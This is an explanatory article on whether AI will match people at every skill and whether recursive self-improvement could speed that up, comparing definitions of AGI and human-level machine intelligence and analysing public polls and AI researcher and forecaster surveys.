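# Whether AI will match people at every skill, and whether self-improvement could bring it there quickly

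## What would it mean for AI to match people at every skill?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does mental work, such as answering questions, translating, writing programs or reading a scan for signs of disease. For most of the field's history, each system did one such job. Today's leading systems are general-purpose, so a single system can draft a contract, repair a program and work through a physics problem. According to Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, these systems pass licensing exams in law and medicine and answer PhD-level science questions as well as specialists do. They also fail at some basic tasks, and researchers call this uneven profile "jagged".

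Many people, including some experts, think machines will always fall short of humans at something, or at least will for decades. Others expect AI to close every gap, and some of them also think that AI able to do AI research could then quickly improve itself well past human ability.

### Never, not with today's methods, not soon

Someone who doubts that AI will match people at every skill may think it never will, because some skill depends on something a machine cannot have. Or they may think that today's methods are not enough, and that language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, will stop improving before they get there unless somebody finds a new idea. Or they may doubt only that it will happen soon. People often switch between these claims when they argue, although evidence that refutes one may not refute the other two.

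Suppose neuroscientists copied the workings of a human brain into software, and the copy could do whatever the original could. That would disprove the claim that AI will never match people at every skill. Critics who doubt that language models can get there could still be right, because the copy wouldn't use a language model. And if the project took until 2150, people who predicted that AI wouldn't match us soon would have been right too.

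If language models kept improving at each of their weak skills as developers trained them with more data and computing power ("compute"), that would remove the doubt about today's methods. Even then, the last steps could be slow. If each step took ten times the compute of the one before, a shortage of chips, electricity or money might delay AI that matches people at every skill for decades.

Fast progress counts mainly against the view that AI won't match people soon, and less against the view that it never will. ARC-AGI-3 tests learning on the spot by putting an AI in unfamiliar interactive environments without instructions, so that it has to work out the goal itself. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels. Anyone who expected that skill to take decades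 was wrong, but someone who believes that no machine will ever write a great novel has no reason yet to change their mind.

Some well-known sceptics doubt the timing, while others doubt the method. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, doubts the timing and has put human-level AI about a decade away, according to *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025). Khoja and Hiscott themselves think that ordinary research and engineering will mostly suffice. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, quoted in R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, objects to the method and calls language models "deeply flawed imitators". Some researchers doubt today's methods without expecting a long wait, a combination that the public debate rarely allows for. Cybernews, a news site, polled 103 researchers in October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, only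 3.9% called human-level AI unachievable, 52.4% thought it needed a fundamental breakthrough, and about two thirds thought it was already here or at most five years off. The poll was small, but at least 19 of the 103 must have held both of the last two views.

### What counts as human level

AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, uses one of the strictest definitions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) defines *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI) as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents had to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and consider whether the machines could exist, not whether anyone would adopt them. *Full automation of labor* (FAOL) applies the same test to jobs and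 is reached when, for every occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than people.

In the latest survey, the date by which researchers gave full automation of labor (FAOL) even odds was 56 years later than their date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), as Portfolio reports in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). In theory the two are nearly the same event, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Grace and colleagues, who found an even wider gap in 2023, say they do not know what accounts for it. A forecast for "human-level AI" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what question the forecasters were asked.

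*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is a looser term for AI at about human level across a wide range of tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study that language models mostly drafted and the researchers checked, treats AGI as a family of related concepts. The study also mistakenly describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment, whereas the survey's wording concerns only what machines could do. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". An older definition, from 1997, describes AI that is usable in nearly any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, traces that definition to writing on international security.

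Because AGI is so loosely defined, people can announce it without claiming much. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought "we're there". AGI Society points out that neither gave a definition or a test. Some months earlier Huang had made a similar claim with a modest definition: an AI agent that creates a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero, R&D World reports.

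*Superintelligence* is AI far more able than the best humans in practically every field. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) uses its own version, machine intelligence that is "vastly better than humans at all professions", where "better" can mean either vastly more capable or vastly cheaper. By that definition, a machine no better than a good human professional would qualify if it cost almost nothing to run, though most people don't picture superintelligence that way.

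### How the bar moves

What it would mean for AI to match people depends on which people are the standard. An earlier survey definition, also called HLMI, had machines doing most professions "at least as well as a typical human". That could mean a typical practitioner or a typical member of the public. The second reading sets no real standard for most skilled work, since most people cannot draft a patent or remove an appendix. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song, Szegedy and colleagues, 2025) uses a well-educated adult, whose abilities it divides into ten domains such as reasoning and memory. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of 2025, scored 57% on its scale. The most demanding of these standards is Google DeepMind's highest level of AGI, a system that outperforms every skilled human.

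Some studies set a lower bar than any of these. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers judge AI output on thousands of text-based work tasks. They project success rates of 88% to 97% on most such tasks by 2030 if recent trends continue, where success means "minimally sufficient quality". The projection could therefore prove correct even if good practitioners were still much better than AI at these tasks.

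It also matters whether one system has to do everything. No single person is a first-rate surgeon, composer and tax lawyer, so requiring one machine to be all three is stricter than anything we ask of people. The wording of HLMI and FAOL allows a different machine for each job, but a claim about a particular product has to hold for that product alone. Within days of the September claims, OpenAI published a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. The proof came from an unreleased internal model, and Astra formalised and verified it. AGI Society argues that such a result is much stronger evidence about what AI can do than about what Astra can do.

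The remaining choices are whether to include physical work and whether to limit cost. HLMI covers every task, so a machine that cannot wire a house or fold laundry doesn't qualify, however good it is at mathematics. Many definitions of AGI leave out physical work, so they don't require capable robots. A definition with no cost limit would count a machine that needed a data centre and a week to do what a clerk does in a morning.

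The forecasting panel LEAP (Longitudinal Expert AI Panel) had to settle all of these points when it took up AGI in spring 2026. Its definition, which the Forecasting Research Institute gives in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, is a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions:

- In every primarily non-physical occupation it can outperform the 90th-percentile professional, at 2025 levels of performance, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
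- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

To count as AGI under LEAP's definition, a system doing bookkeeping must outperform someone who is better than nine in ten bookkeepers, but not necessarily the best one. It may fail completely at a tenth of the tasks, even if those are the ones clients care about most. The test covers every desk occupation, but not electricians, and a system that passed in all of them except psychotherapy would not be AGI. If an hour of a bookkeeper's work costs $60, the machine may cost up to $300 for the same work. At $200 it would satisfy LEAP but fail HLMI, which requires machines to be cheaper than people. The human standard is fixed at 2025, so it does not rise if professionals get better with the help of AI.

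The definition also excludes a system that a company keeps to itself, because the system must be on sale. Capability, use and social effect can arrive years apart. Sarma and colleagues note that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. Even careful people word the definition inconsistently. A footnote to the Institute's own post describes the AGI bar as exceeding "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is much harder to meet than the 90th percentile.

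### Capable or indistinguishable

An AI is as capable as a person if it gets results as good, and indistinguishable from a person if a judge cannot tell the two apart. Neither property implies the other. A chatbot that replies within two seconds in any of forty languages is so capable that it is obviously not human. To pass for a person at arithmetic, a machine has to work more slowly and less accurately than it can. A program can also sound human in a conversation about plumbing while giving advice that would cause flooding. Marcus thinks that much of the present excitement about AI rests on the Eliza effect, people's tendency to treat programs as if they had human-like abilities.

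Grace and colleagues used both standards in one survey. Its 39 milestones included writing new songs that are indistinguishable from a hit artist's real ones and having a two-legged robot outrun people in a 5 km city race. The robot could meet its milestone without being mistaken for a human runner. In the Turing test, a judge converses by text and must tell a machine from a human. This tests indistinguishability in conversation, so passing it doesn't show how good the machine would be at surgery or tax law.

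### What there is to improve in an AI system

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing nodes joined by connections. Each connection has an adjustable strength, called a *weight*. During training, the network repeatedly predicts the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing, and after each error an algorithm shifts the weights slightly to make the right prediction more likely. Developers then train the model further to answer questions, reason through problems and use tools. An *agent* is a model that acts over many steps. To make one, programmers put an ordinary program, called a *scaffold*, around the model. The scaffold gives the model a goal, carries out the action the model's output specifies, such as running code or opening a page, then feeds back the result and repeats.

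An AI that rewrites its own code could therefore be changing very different things. One is its scaffold, which is readable text that an agent can edit in minutes and test immediately. The gain can be large. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra scored 62.7% with a standard scaffold that works for any company's model and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. But a better scaffold only helps the model use abilities it already has.

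The code that runs the training is just as readable, but editing it doesn't change the existing model. The edit helps only when someone trains a new model, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues. Most of a model's ability is in its weights, which are billions of unlabelled numbers that nobody wrote and whose workings researchers still understand poorly. In practice, improving the weights takes more training.

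A common measure of how far an agent gets on its own is the *time horizon*, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes with a stated reliability. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mainly in software, has models attempt the same tasks, and estimates the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50% or 80%. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the 80% horizon for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model in May 2026 was 3 hours and 6 minutes. This means the model should succeed at four in five of the tasks that take a skilled person about three hours. The model may need far less time, and the figure does not apply to work unlike the tasks in the set.

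### The argument in two steps

The argument that AI could rapidly surpass people combines the claim that AI can reach human level across skills with the idea of *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI makes better AI, which is better at making the next improvement. If that process accelerates and takes AI far past people in a short time, it is called an *intelligence explosion*. AI Impacts asked researchers about a version in which AI systems do nearly all research and development, and the feedback makes technological progress more than ten times faster within five years.

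AI could match people at every skill and then improve only gradually, held up by slow experiments or scarce chips. It could also begin improving itself before it matches people at everything, because self-improvement requires only the skills that go into AI research. A lasting human lead in nursing or carpentry would not prevent an intelligence explosion. The researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) expected AI to take over AI research in stages: first tools that speed up programming, then systems that handle parts of a project under human direction, and finally systems that run whole research cycles. Nearly all were willing to discuss an explosion as though it followed naturally from there, but they differed widely on when it would happen and how fast.

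## What does the public expect AI to be able to do?

In an October 2025 poll for Yahoo, YouGov (2025) asked 1,770 American adults how likely each of five predictions about AI was to come true at some point in the future. 61% said it was likely that AI "will continue to improve, but it will never surpass human intelligence", and 64% said it was likely that AI would be able to perform any intellectual task a human can. Because the two shares add up to 125%, at least 25% of respondents must have called both predictions likely, and as many as 61% may have.

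Those respondents may not have been confused, since someone who expects AI to match people but not surpass them can call both predictions likely. The second prediction also sets no standard of quality, so an AI that could write only dull novels would still count as able to write novels. And some people probably think of intelligence as more than a collection of tasks.

It is hard to hold both views for long, though. A machine that did every intellectual task as well as people would also be much faster at many of them and better at arithmetic, so "level with humans" would be a poor description of it. Few respondents probably thought this through, since it was the 54th question in a survey that also had later questions about Halloween candy and the World Series.

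### Agreeing with whatever is on offer

Some of the overlap may come from acquiescence, people's tendency to agree with whatever statement a survey shows them. A majority agreed with each of the five predictions in the YouGov survey. Besides the first two, 60% thought AI would probably help to solve problems like cancer and climate change, 63% that it would become too intellectually advanced for humans to control, and 53% that it would destroy humanity. At least 24% must have said both that AI will never surpass human intelligence and that it will be too advanced to control, two views that are harder to reconcile.

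The answer options also pushed people to take a side. On the previous question, 13% of the sample weren't sure whether AI would be good or bad for humanity. The five predictions had no "not sure" option, and nearly everyone picked "likely" or "unlikely". Most of the "likely" answers were the weaker "somewhat likely". Only 22% called it very likely that AI will never surpass human intelligence, and 22%, possibly all different people, called it very likely that AI will do any intellectual task.

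Pollsters can measure acquiescence by giving a random half of the sample the opposite statement. YouGov split its sample in a similar way for a question in the same survey about demolishing the East Wing of the White House, showing only half the respondents a supportive quotation from President Trump, but it gave everybody the same predictions about AI. A rough substitute is to compare the result with another American poll, listed in AI Impacts' catalogue of surveys, in which 52% thought that "AI will become smarter than humans". If 61% expect that AI will never surpass us and 52% expect that it will, this suggests that some people would agree with both. However, the two polls had different respondents, and the second presented the claim as one of a list of risks.

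People don't agree with every claim about AI. In a poll for *The Economist* from 29 May to 1 June 2026, YouGov (2026) asked about a claim adapted from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, that a superintelligence would kill everyone on Earth, no matter who built it. 22% agreed and 50% disagreed. Far fewer people agreed with this than the 53% who had called it likely that AI will destroy humanity, but Yudkowsky's claim is more extreme because it rules out a superintelligence that spares us.

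### Already, in the future or never

YouGov's surveys on robots avoid part of this problem by making people choose one statement. Our World in Data's *Robot intelligence survey* (2026) gives the American wording. Respondents can say that most robots have already developed higher levels of intelligence than humans, that robots will be able to do so in the future, or that they never will. They can also choose "none of these" or "don't know". YouGov has asked a little over 1,000 American adults this question about twice a year since January 2021. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026) points out that few questions about AI have been asked over such a long period.

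When YouGov asked Britons an early version of this question, 21% said robots had already overtaken humans, 38% said they would in time, and 20% doubted they ever would. TruePublica's *How intelligent do Brits think robots are* (October 2023) reported newer figures from YouGov's British tracker, in which 50% said robots would overtake humans in the future, 19% said they never would, and 18% didn't know. That left at most 13% who said it had already happened, so if anything, fewer Britons believed robots had overtaken humans and more expected them to.

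A fifth of the British chose "never" when they could choose only one answer, while 61% of Americans called "never surpass" likely. Part of that difference may be national, but much of it surely comes from the question format. The share choosing "never" may even overstate how many people expect machines to fall short, because the statement is about *higher* intelligence, so someone who expects robots to become exactly as intelligent as people should also choose it.

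Survey answers about robots are also hard to interpret because people use the word "robot" for different things. In the early British survey, 61% counted things like driverless cars and automatic vacuum cleaners as robots, 49% counted Alexa or Siri, and 18% counted none of the technologies YouGov listed. Someone thinking of a vacuum cleaner may well say that robots will never be cleverer than humans, but could still expect a language model to be.

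### When people expect it

People tend to give early dates when polls ask for one. In one survey by Public First, a research consultancy, respondents on average expected human-level AGI between 2023 and 2029, and 28% believed it had already happened. In Public First's separate poll of Americans, 55% expected AI to reach human-level intelligence by the end of the 2030s, compared with 56% the year before. They expected it to be significantly more intelligent than people by the end of the 2040s.

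The 28% presumably had something like a fluent chatbot in mind, since no system at the time came near the stricter definitions of AGI. An older survey left less room for such a loose reading. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, part of a 2019 report by Zhang and Dafoe on American opinion, defined the term for respondents as machines able to do almost all economically relevant tasks "better than the median human (today) at each task". It asked them to ignore tasks that law or custom restricts to humans, and to give the probability that such machines would exist in 10, 20 and 50 years. A respondent could therefore put the chance at 20% within ten years and 70% within fifty, expressing uncertainty that a single date or a choice between "likely" and "unlikely" would hide.

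### Better than whom?

Two polls on AI's present ability from the summer of 2026 had quite different results. In the poll for *The Economist*, 43% of Americans said that AI's thinking and reasoning were worse than those of humans, 21% said about the same and 17% said better. About six weeks later, from 16 to 20 July, YouGov asked 1,110 adult citizens whether AI could think better or worse than *the average person*, and 33% said better, 29% worse and 25% about the same.

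The share of people who thought AI was better doubled in six weeks, probably because YouGov compared AI with "humans" in one question and "the average person" in the other. "Humans" can bring to mind the best that people have done, while "the average person" may bring to mind someone less capable. AI did not improve enough in that time to explain the change. YouGov did not run the two wordings side by side, so some of the difference may have other causes.

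The July answers also depended on how respondents felt about the people in the comparison. 52% said AI was better at thinking than Donald Trump, and 51% said the same about Joe Biden. Democrats and Republicans were each much more likely to rate AI above members of the other party than above members of their own. Of the 14 individuals in the poll, only the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson came out ahead of AI, by 27% to 23%. The 14 included "you", and more Americans rated AI above themselves than below.

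Respondents did not make fine distinctions between levels of skill. They put AI ahead of the average person by four points and ahead of the average college professor by one, which is well within the poll's margin of error of about four points. AI's lead over the average high school student was much larger, at 27 points.

### The skills people keep for humans

The differences between skills are much larger. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) asked 1,122 American adult citizens how AI compares with professionals at certain skills now and how it will compare in a decade. The table combines the "much" and "somewhat" answers for eight of the skills and leaves out people who said "about equal" or weren't sure.

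| Skill | AI better now | AI worse now | AI better in ten years | AI worse in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 42% | 22% | 57% | 14% |
| Creating software | 29% | 27% | 44% | 19% |
| Conducting scientific research | 24% | 39% | 34% | 27% |
| Diagnosing medical conditions | 20% | 43% | 32% | 32% |
| Creating visual art | 20% | 42% | 28% | 35% |
| Driving cars | 16% | 54% | 23% | 42% |
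| Providing customer service | 15% | 50% | 25% | 42% |
| Conducting therapy | 11% | 58% | 16% | 51% |

People expected AI to improve at all of these, but not by much over ten years. For the later date, YouGov asked about 22 skills. A majority expected AI to still be worse than professionals at only four: making complex ethical decisions (58%), judging court cases (54%), writing stand-up comedy (54%) and conducting therapy. On 13 of the 22, more people expected AI to be equal or better than expected it to be worse, though by only one point for surgery. For running a business, writing novels and choosing job candidates, more people expected AI to be worse, but they were not a majority.

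These expectations barely changed between June 2023 and August 2025, even though language models improved greatly. When YouGov asked Americans about 30 tasks in 2023, 55% expected AI to be better than professionals at translation within a decade. The figure was 46% for weather forecasting and 43% for software. In 2025 the three figures were 57%, 48% and 44%. Therapy stayed at 16%, and complex ethical decisions fell from 16% to 13%. The lowest figure YouGov reported in 2023 was 12%, for looking after children or the elderly.

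In July 2026, more Americans still thought AI was worse than people at creativity (37%) than thought it was better (25%). For questions that require factual knowledge, 44% thought AI was better and 18% thought it was worse. Opinion was closer on complex reasoning, with 33% saying AI was better and 28% saying it was worse.

Many people also doubt that a machine can understand or feel. In the poll for *The Economist*, 83% agreed with a statement adapted from Pope Leo XIV that AI does not know what love, work, friendship or responsibility mean. In the early British survey, 45% thought robots would never develop the emotional capacities to form relationships with humans, more than twice as many as thought they would never be more intelligent. People with these doubts may still expect AI to be capable. Someone can think that a machine will never know what friendship is and still expect it to give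 better advice to a friend in trouble.

Some surveys mark beliefs about AI's abilities as right or wrong. *FLI Advanced AI Survey Analysis* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, scored Americans on their knowledge of what AI can do. Many knew that it can translate correctly, and many gave the expected answers that it cannot feel genuine emotions or run a successful company. Just under half correctly assessed its ability to deceive humans. The scoring is reasonable for translation and deception, which researchers can test, but philosophers still argue about whether a machine has genuine emotions.

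### Users and non-users, young and old

In a July 2026 poll, people who use AI a lot were more likely than those who rarely or never use it to say that it beats humans at factual knowledge, at complex reasoning and at creativity. This may be because they have seen it do more. But people who were already impressed by AI are also more likely to start using it, and the poll can't separate these explanations.

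Age has no consistent effect. In the poll for *The Economist*, 48% of adults under 45 said that AI already reasons as well as humans or better, compared with 31% of older adults. Younger people were also more confident in machines in the early British survey, where 12% of those aged 18 to 24 said robots would never overtake us, compared with 26% of those over 55. But in the Yahoo survey, 65% of both the youngest and the oldest Americans thought it likely that AI will never surpass human intelligence.

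Older Americans expected more of AI than younger ones on particular skills, reversing the usual pattern. In August 2025, 43% of Americans under 30 expected AI to be better than professional translators in a decade, compared with 65% of those over 65. For scientific research, the figures were 23% and 41%. Each group had more than 200 people, so gaps that wide are unlikely to be due to chance. Lack of experience doesn't explain young people's doubts either, since only 21% of them never used AI tools, compared with 41% of the over-65s. Perhaps older people find it easier to believe that AI will outdo professionals because they won't have to compete with it themselves, but none of these polls tested that.

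### How many expect AI to stay behind

Most Americans expect a human therapist, judge or comedian to still be better than AI in the mid-2030s, but most do not expect that of a translator or a programmer. It is therefore fair to say that the public expects AI to stay behind people, but only for certain skills and for the next ten years or so.

Only a minority of people doubt that AI will ever match humans at every skill. In the Yahoo survey, 36% called it unlikely that AI will ever be able to do every intellectual task a human can, including 10% of the sample who called it "not likely at all". The 61% who thought AI would likely "never surpass" humans are a poor measure of this doubt, since many of them also expected AI to do every intellectual task. The real number of doubters could be higher if some people said "likely" because they tend to agree with survey statements, or if people have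 physical skills in mind, which the question left out. All these polls were also taken before the September 2026 announcements that AGI had arrived.

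## What do AI researchers and forecasters expect?

AI researchers expect human-level machines much sooner than they did ten years ago. AI Impacts has surveyed authors at leading AI conferences and journals four times, asking nearly the same questions. In 2016, respondents gave even odds that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, would exist by 2061. The date was 2059 in the next survey, reported in Grace (2022), *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, and 2047 in the 2023 survey. Researchers who answered in December 2024 gave 2042, according to Portfolio, which covered the results when they came out in September 2026.

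The wait that researchers expect fell from 45 years to 18 over eight years. Eight years of that 27-year drop are the time that passed, and the other 19 come from researchers expecting an earlier date. Most of that shift came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Those two surveys did not sample quite the same group, because in 2023 the organisers began inviting authors from six conferences and journals instead of two. The newest estimate is also already dated, because the respondents had not seen any model released in 2025 or 2026.

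### How thousands of guesses become one date

Half of the survey's respondents estimate how many years it will take for the chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half are given three numbers of years and estimate the chance of HLMI within each. Analysts fit a smooth curve to each person's three answers, average the curves, and find the year when the average curve passes 50%.

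Forecasts depend heavily on how the question is asked. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the raw answers from 2023. Respondents had been randomly assigned to one of two forms of the question. When asked for the year at which the chance would reach 50%, they gave a median answer of 2043, 20 years away. Respondents who instead estimated the chance by a given year gave a median of 30% at 20 years and 50% at 40 years, or 2063. The wording alone therefore moved the date by about twenty years. The published date of 2047 combines the two sets of answers.

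A single year also doesn't show how unsure the researchers are. The averaged curve behind the 2047 figure gives a 20% chance of HLMI by 2031 and an 80% chance by 2110. Adamczewski prefers to report a range. He merged the answers about tasks with those about occupations and used the median respondent's probability instead of the average, which gave a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Using the median changes the result a good deal, but he has very little confidence that it is the better choice. He is much more confident that summaries should show how much the experts disagree. A quarter of them put the chance by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%.

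### Every task by 2042, every job by 2098

AI Impacts also asks about full automation of labor (FAOL), which sets the same standard for whole occupations. The dates for even odds are far later than those for HLMI:

| Researchers answered in | Even odds of HLMI | Even odds of FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

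This is very hard to make sense of. A surgeon's job consists of tasks such as examining patients, reading scans, operating, and explaining the result to the family. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do all of these, and the same goes for any other job. FAOL should therefore arrive no later than HLMI, and it could arrive earlier, because some tasks may not belong to any occupation.

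HLMI covers every task, including deciding what to do next and fitting the pieces of a job together, so the need for those skills can't explain the gap. Slow adoption can't explain it either, because neither question is about adoption.

According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, most questions go to a random fraction of the respondents, so the two dates can come largely from different people, and individual researchers need not have contradicted themselves. But random groups of this size should hold much the same views on average, so the difference between the dates probably comes from the questions themselves. Portfolio reports that the organisers also think differences in definition and framing may contribute.

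One plausible explanation is that the two questions make respondents think of different things. They may read "every task" as a list of tests on which models keep improving, while "every occupation" leads them to look for the hardest case. If they think of a nursery teacher or a plumber, they may find it difficult to imagine a machine that could do the job. If so, either the HLMI date is too early because respondents overlook the hard tasks, or the FAOL date is too late because they assume that a machine they can't picture can't be built, but we can't tell which from the survey.

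Researchers are also split on FAOL. When Adamczewski plotted their probabilities for 2080 and 2100, he found one large group near zero and another near 100%, so an average near 50% doesn't mean that the typical researcher is unsure. Some respondents seem to have meant "never", or close to it. When asked how many years it would take for FAOL to have even odds, the median respondent said 70, but a few enormous answers pulled the mean up to about 784,000.

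Adamczewski found that reports of the 2023 survey gave the forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which had the earlier date, far more often than the one for full automation of labour (FAOL), although the survey's organisers had given both equal prominence. Someone who had read only about FAOL would have concluded that researchers expect human workers to keep an advantage over machines into the next century.

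The two dates answer almost the same question but are half a century apart, so neither is a reliable estimate of when machines will match people. Both dates have moved earlier twice in a row, and this trend is more informative than either date. The wording has barely changed between surveys, so any quirk in it should affect each survey in much the same way.

### Who answers the survey

For the latest survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and 2,052 people responded, a rate of about 10%, compared with 15% in 2023. After removing people invited by mistake, the organisers analysed 1,580 responses.

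Low response rates matter if the people who reply think differently from those who don't. AI Impacts tries to prevent this by paying respondents (about $50 each), sending reminders and describing the topic only as "the future of AI progress". In 2023, 95% of those who answered at least one question finished the survey. The organisers also looked up non-respondents to see how they differed. Women were about two thirds as likely as the average invitee to take part, and people who had been undergraduates in Asia were 84% as likely. Respondents who had studied in Asia expected HLMI earlier than the rest, so a balanced sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date.

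Portfolio notes that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented too, because their employers publish less and less at the conferences the survey draws its names from. Sarma and colleagues worry about the opposite bias, that surveys of AI researchers may include too many people who are optimistic about their own field. These biases could partly cancel out, but nobody has measured by how much.

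AI Impacts defends the survey by pointing out that people who have hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines give the same median risk of human extinction or a similar disaster as everyone else. That is good evidence that worried researchers don't push up the risk figures. It is weaker evidence about the dates, which could still depend on who replies. The organisers accept that the individual forecasts can't be very good. If one expert says 2030 and another says 2100, at least one is badly wrong, and answers that far apart are common in this survey.

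### AGI by majority vote

The forecasting panel LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, which makes it easier to tell whether people have changed their minds or the sample has changed. It includes AI experts, members of the public, and superforecasters, who have a strong record of predicting events of all kinds. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as an affordable, commercially available system that outperforms good professionals at nearly all desk work.

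The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panelists will agree that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The 2050 date assumes that AGI will arrive at some point, so "experts expect AGI by 2050" would be a misleading summary. The experts put the chance that it ever arrives at 80%, and the chance of it arriving by 2050 is half of that. Their answers therefore imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, a 60% chance by 2065, and even odds sometime in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because they combine the medians of two separate questions, but the late 2050s is a fairer comparison with AI Impacts' date of 2042, which doesn't assume that AGI will arrive.

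The panelists were also forecasting how the panel would vote, not only whether AGI would be built. Suppose a panelist thinks there is a 90% chance that somebody will build and sell such a system this century, and a 90% chance that most of the panel will then recognise it as AGI. That panelist should answer 81%. The other 19% includes the chance that AGI exists but most of the panel hasn't recognised it, as well as the chance that it doesn't exist. So an answer of 80% does not mean a 20% chance that AGI is never built.

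Experts could also vote that AGI has arrived before it has. Even a panelist who thinks AGI is impossible could give it a high probability, expecting colleagues to be impressed enough one day to declare it. The claims in September 2026 that AGI had already arrived show how readily people use the word without a test. LEAP's written definition should limit this, but checking a system against the 90th percentile in every desk job would be an enormous undertaking, so most panelists would have to rely on an overall impression. Requiring experts to agree could therefore make the date earlier or later, but it also makes it possible to establish eventually whether the forecast came true.

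As defined, LEAP's AGI is easier to achieve than HLMI, mainly because it leaves out physical work. Yet LEAP's experts gave it a later date than the researchers AI Impacts surveyed gave HLMI, even though LEAP's experts answered sixteen months later and had seen better models. This may be because the two surveys asked different people in different ways, and LEAP's requirement of a majority vote may also make its date later. The gap between the two dates is therefore not an estimate of how long it will take to automate physical work.

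In the same survey, experts gave even odds that by 2030 a model would succeed at least 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours or more. Superforecasters put the date at 2028 and the public put it at 2037. The experts therefore expect about twenty years between a model that can usually complete a day's programming and one that matches good professionals across all desk work. Someone who expects AGI within a few years of the first milestone disagrees with them mainly about how much programming skill carries over to other work.

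The public's later date contrasts with the polls in the previous section, whose respondents often expected human-level AI within a few years or thought it was already here. Those polls let respondents decide what counted as human-level AI. When a question names a specific achievement, the public tends to be more cautious than the experts. Portfolio reports that the public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of LEAP's forecasts. It also notes that the median expert on the panel expects far less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do.

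LEAP's panelists have raised their expectations only a little. The Forecasting Research Institute asked them twice, nine months apart, to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale. Electricity, a "technology of the century", is at level 8. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer, and 11% moved down by more than one level.

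### A share of the panel is not a probability

Forecasts about a panel's opinion easily lead to confusion, as an earlier LEAP question shows. It described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, finishes years of research in days or weeks and develops new cures for cancer without help. *Introducing LEAP*, the post that launched the panel, stated that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%. A reader who had checked the full report replied that the summary seriously misreported the answers.

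The objection is sound. Panelists estimated what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the closest match to what had happened. The experts' average answer was 23% for the rapid scenario. A panelist who felt certain that exactly 23% of the panel would choose it would have answered 23% while thinking there was almost no chance that most experts would call progress rapid. Another might have given the same answer because they saw a 23% chance that everybody would choose it. Because such different beliefs can produce the same answer, the average doesn't give the probability of the rapid scenario.

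The question about AGI avoids this problem, because it asks for the probability that the share will exceed one half.

### How many say never, or not this way

Few researchers say outright that human-level AI is impossible. In the Cybernews poll of October 2026, four of 103 respondents (3.9%) said nobody can build AGI, defined as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Another 22.3% said AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% expected it in three to five years.

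Doubts about today's methods are much more common. In a 2025 survey of 475 people by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to lead to AGI. Playtech reports that in the Cybernews poll, 52.4% thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, 26.2% said today's methods might be enough, and 19.4% said they are enough.

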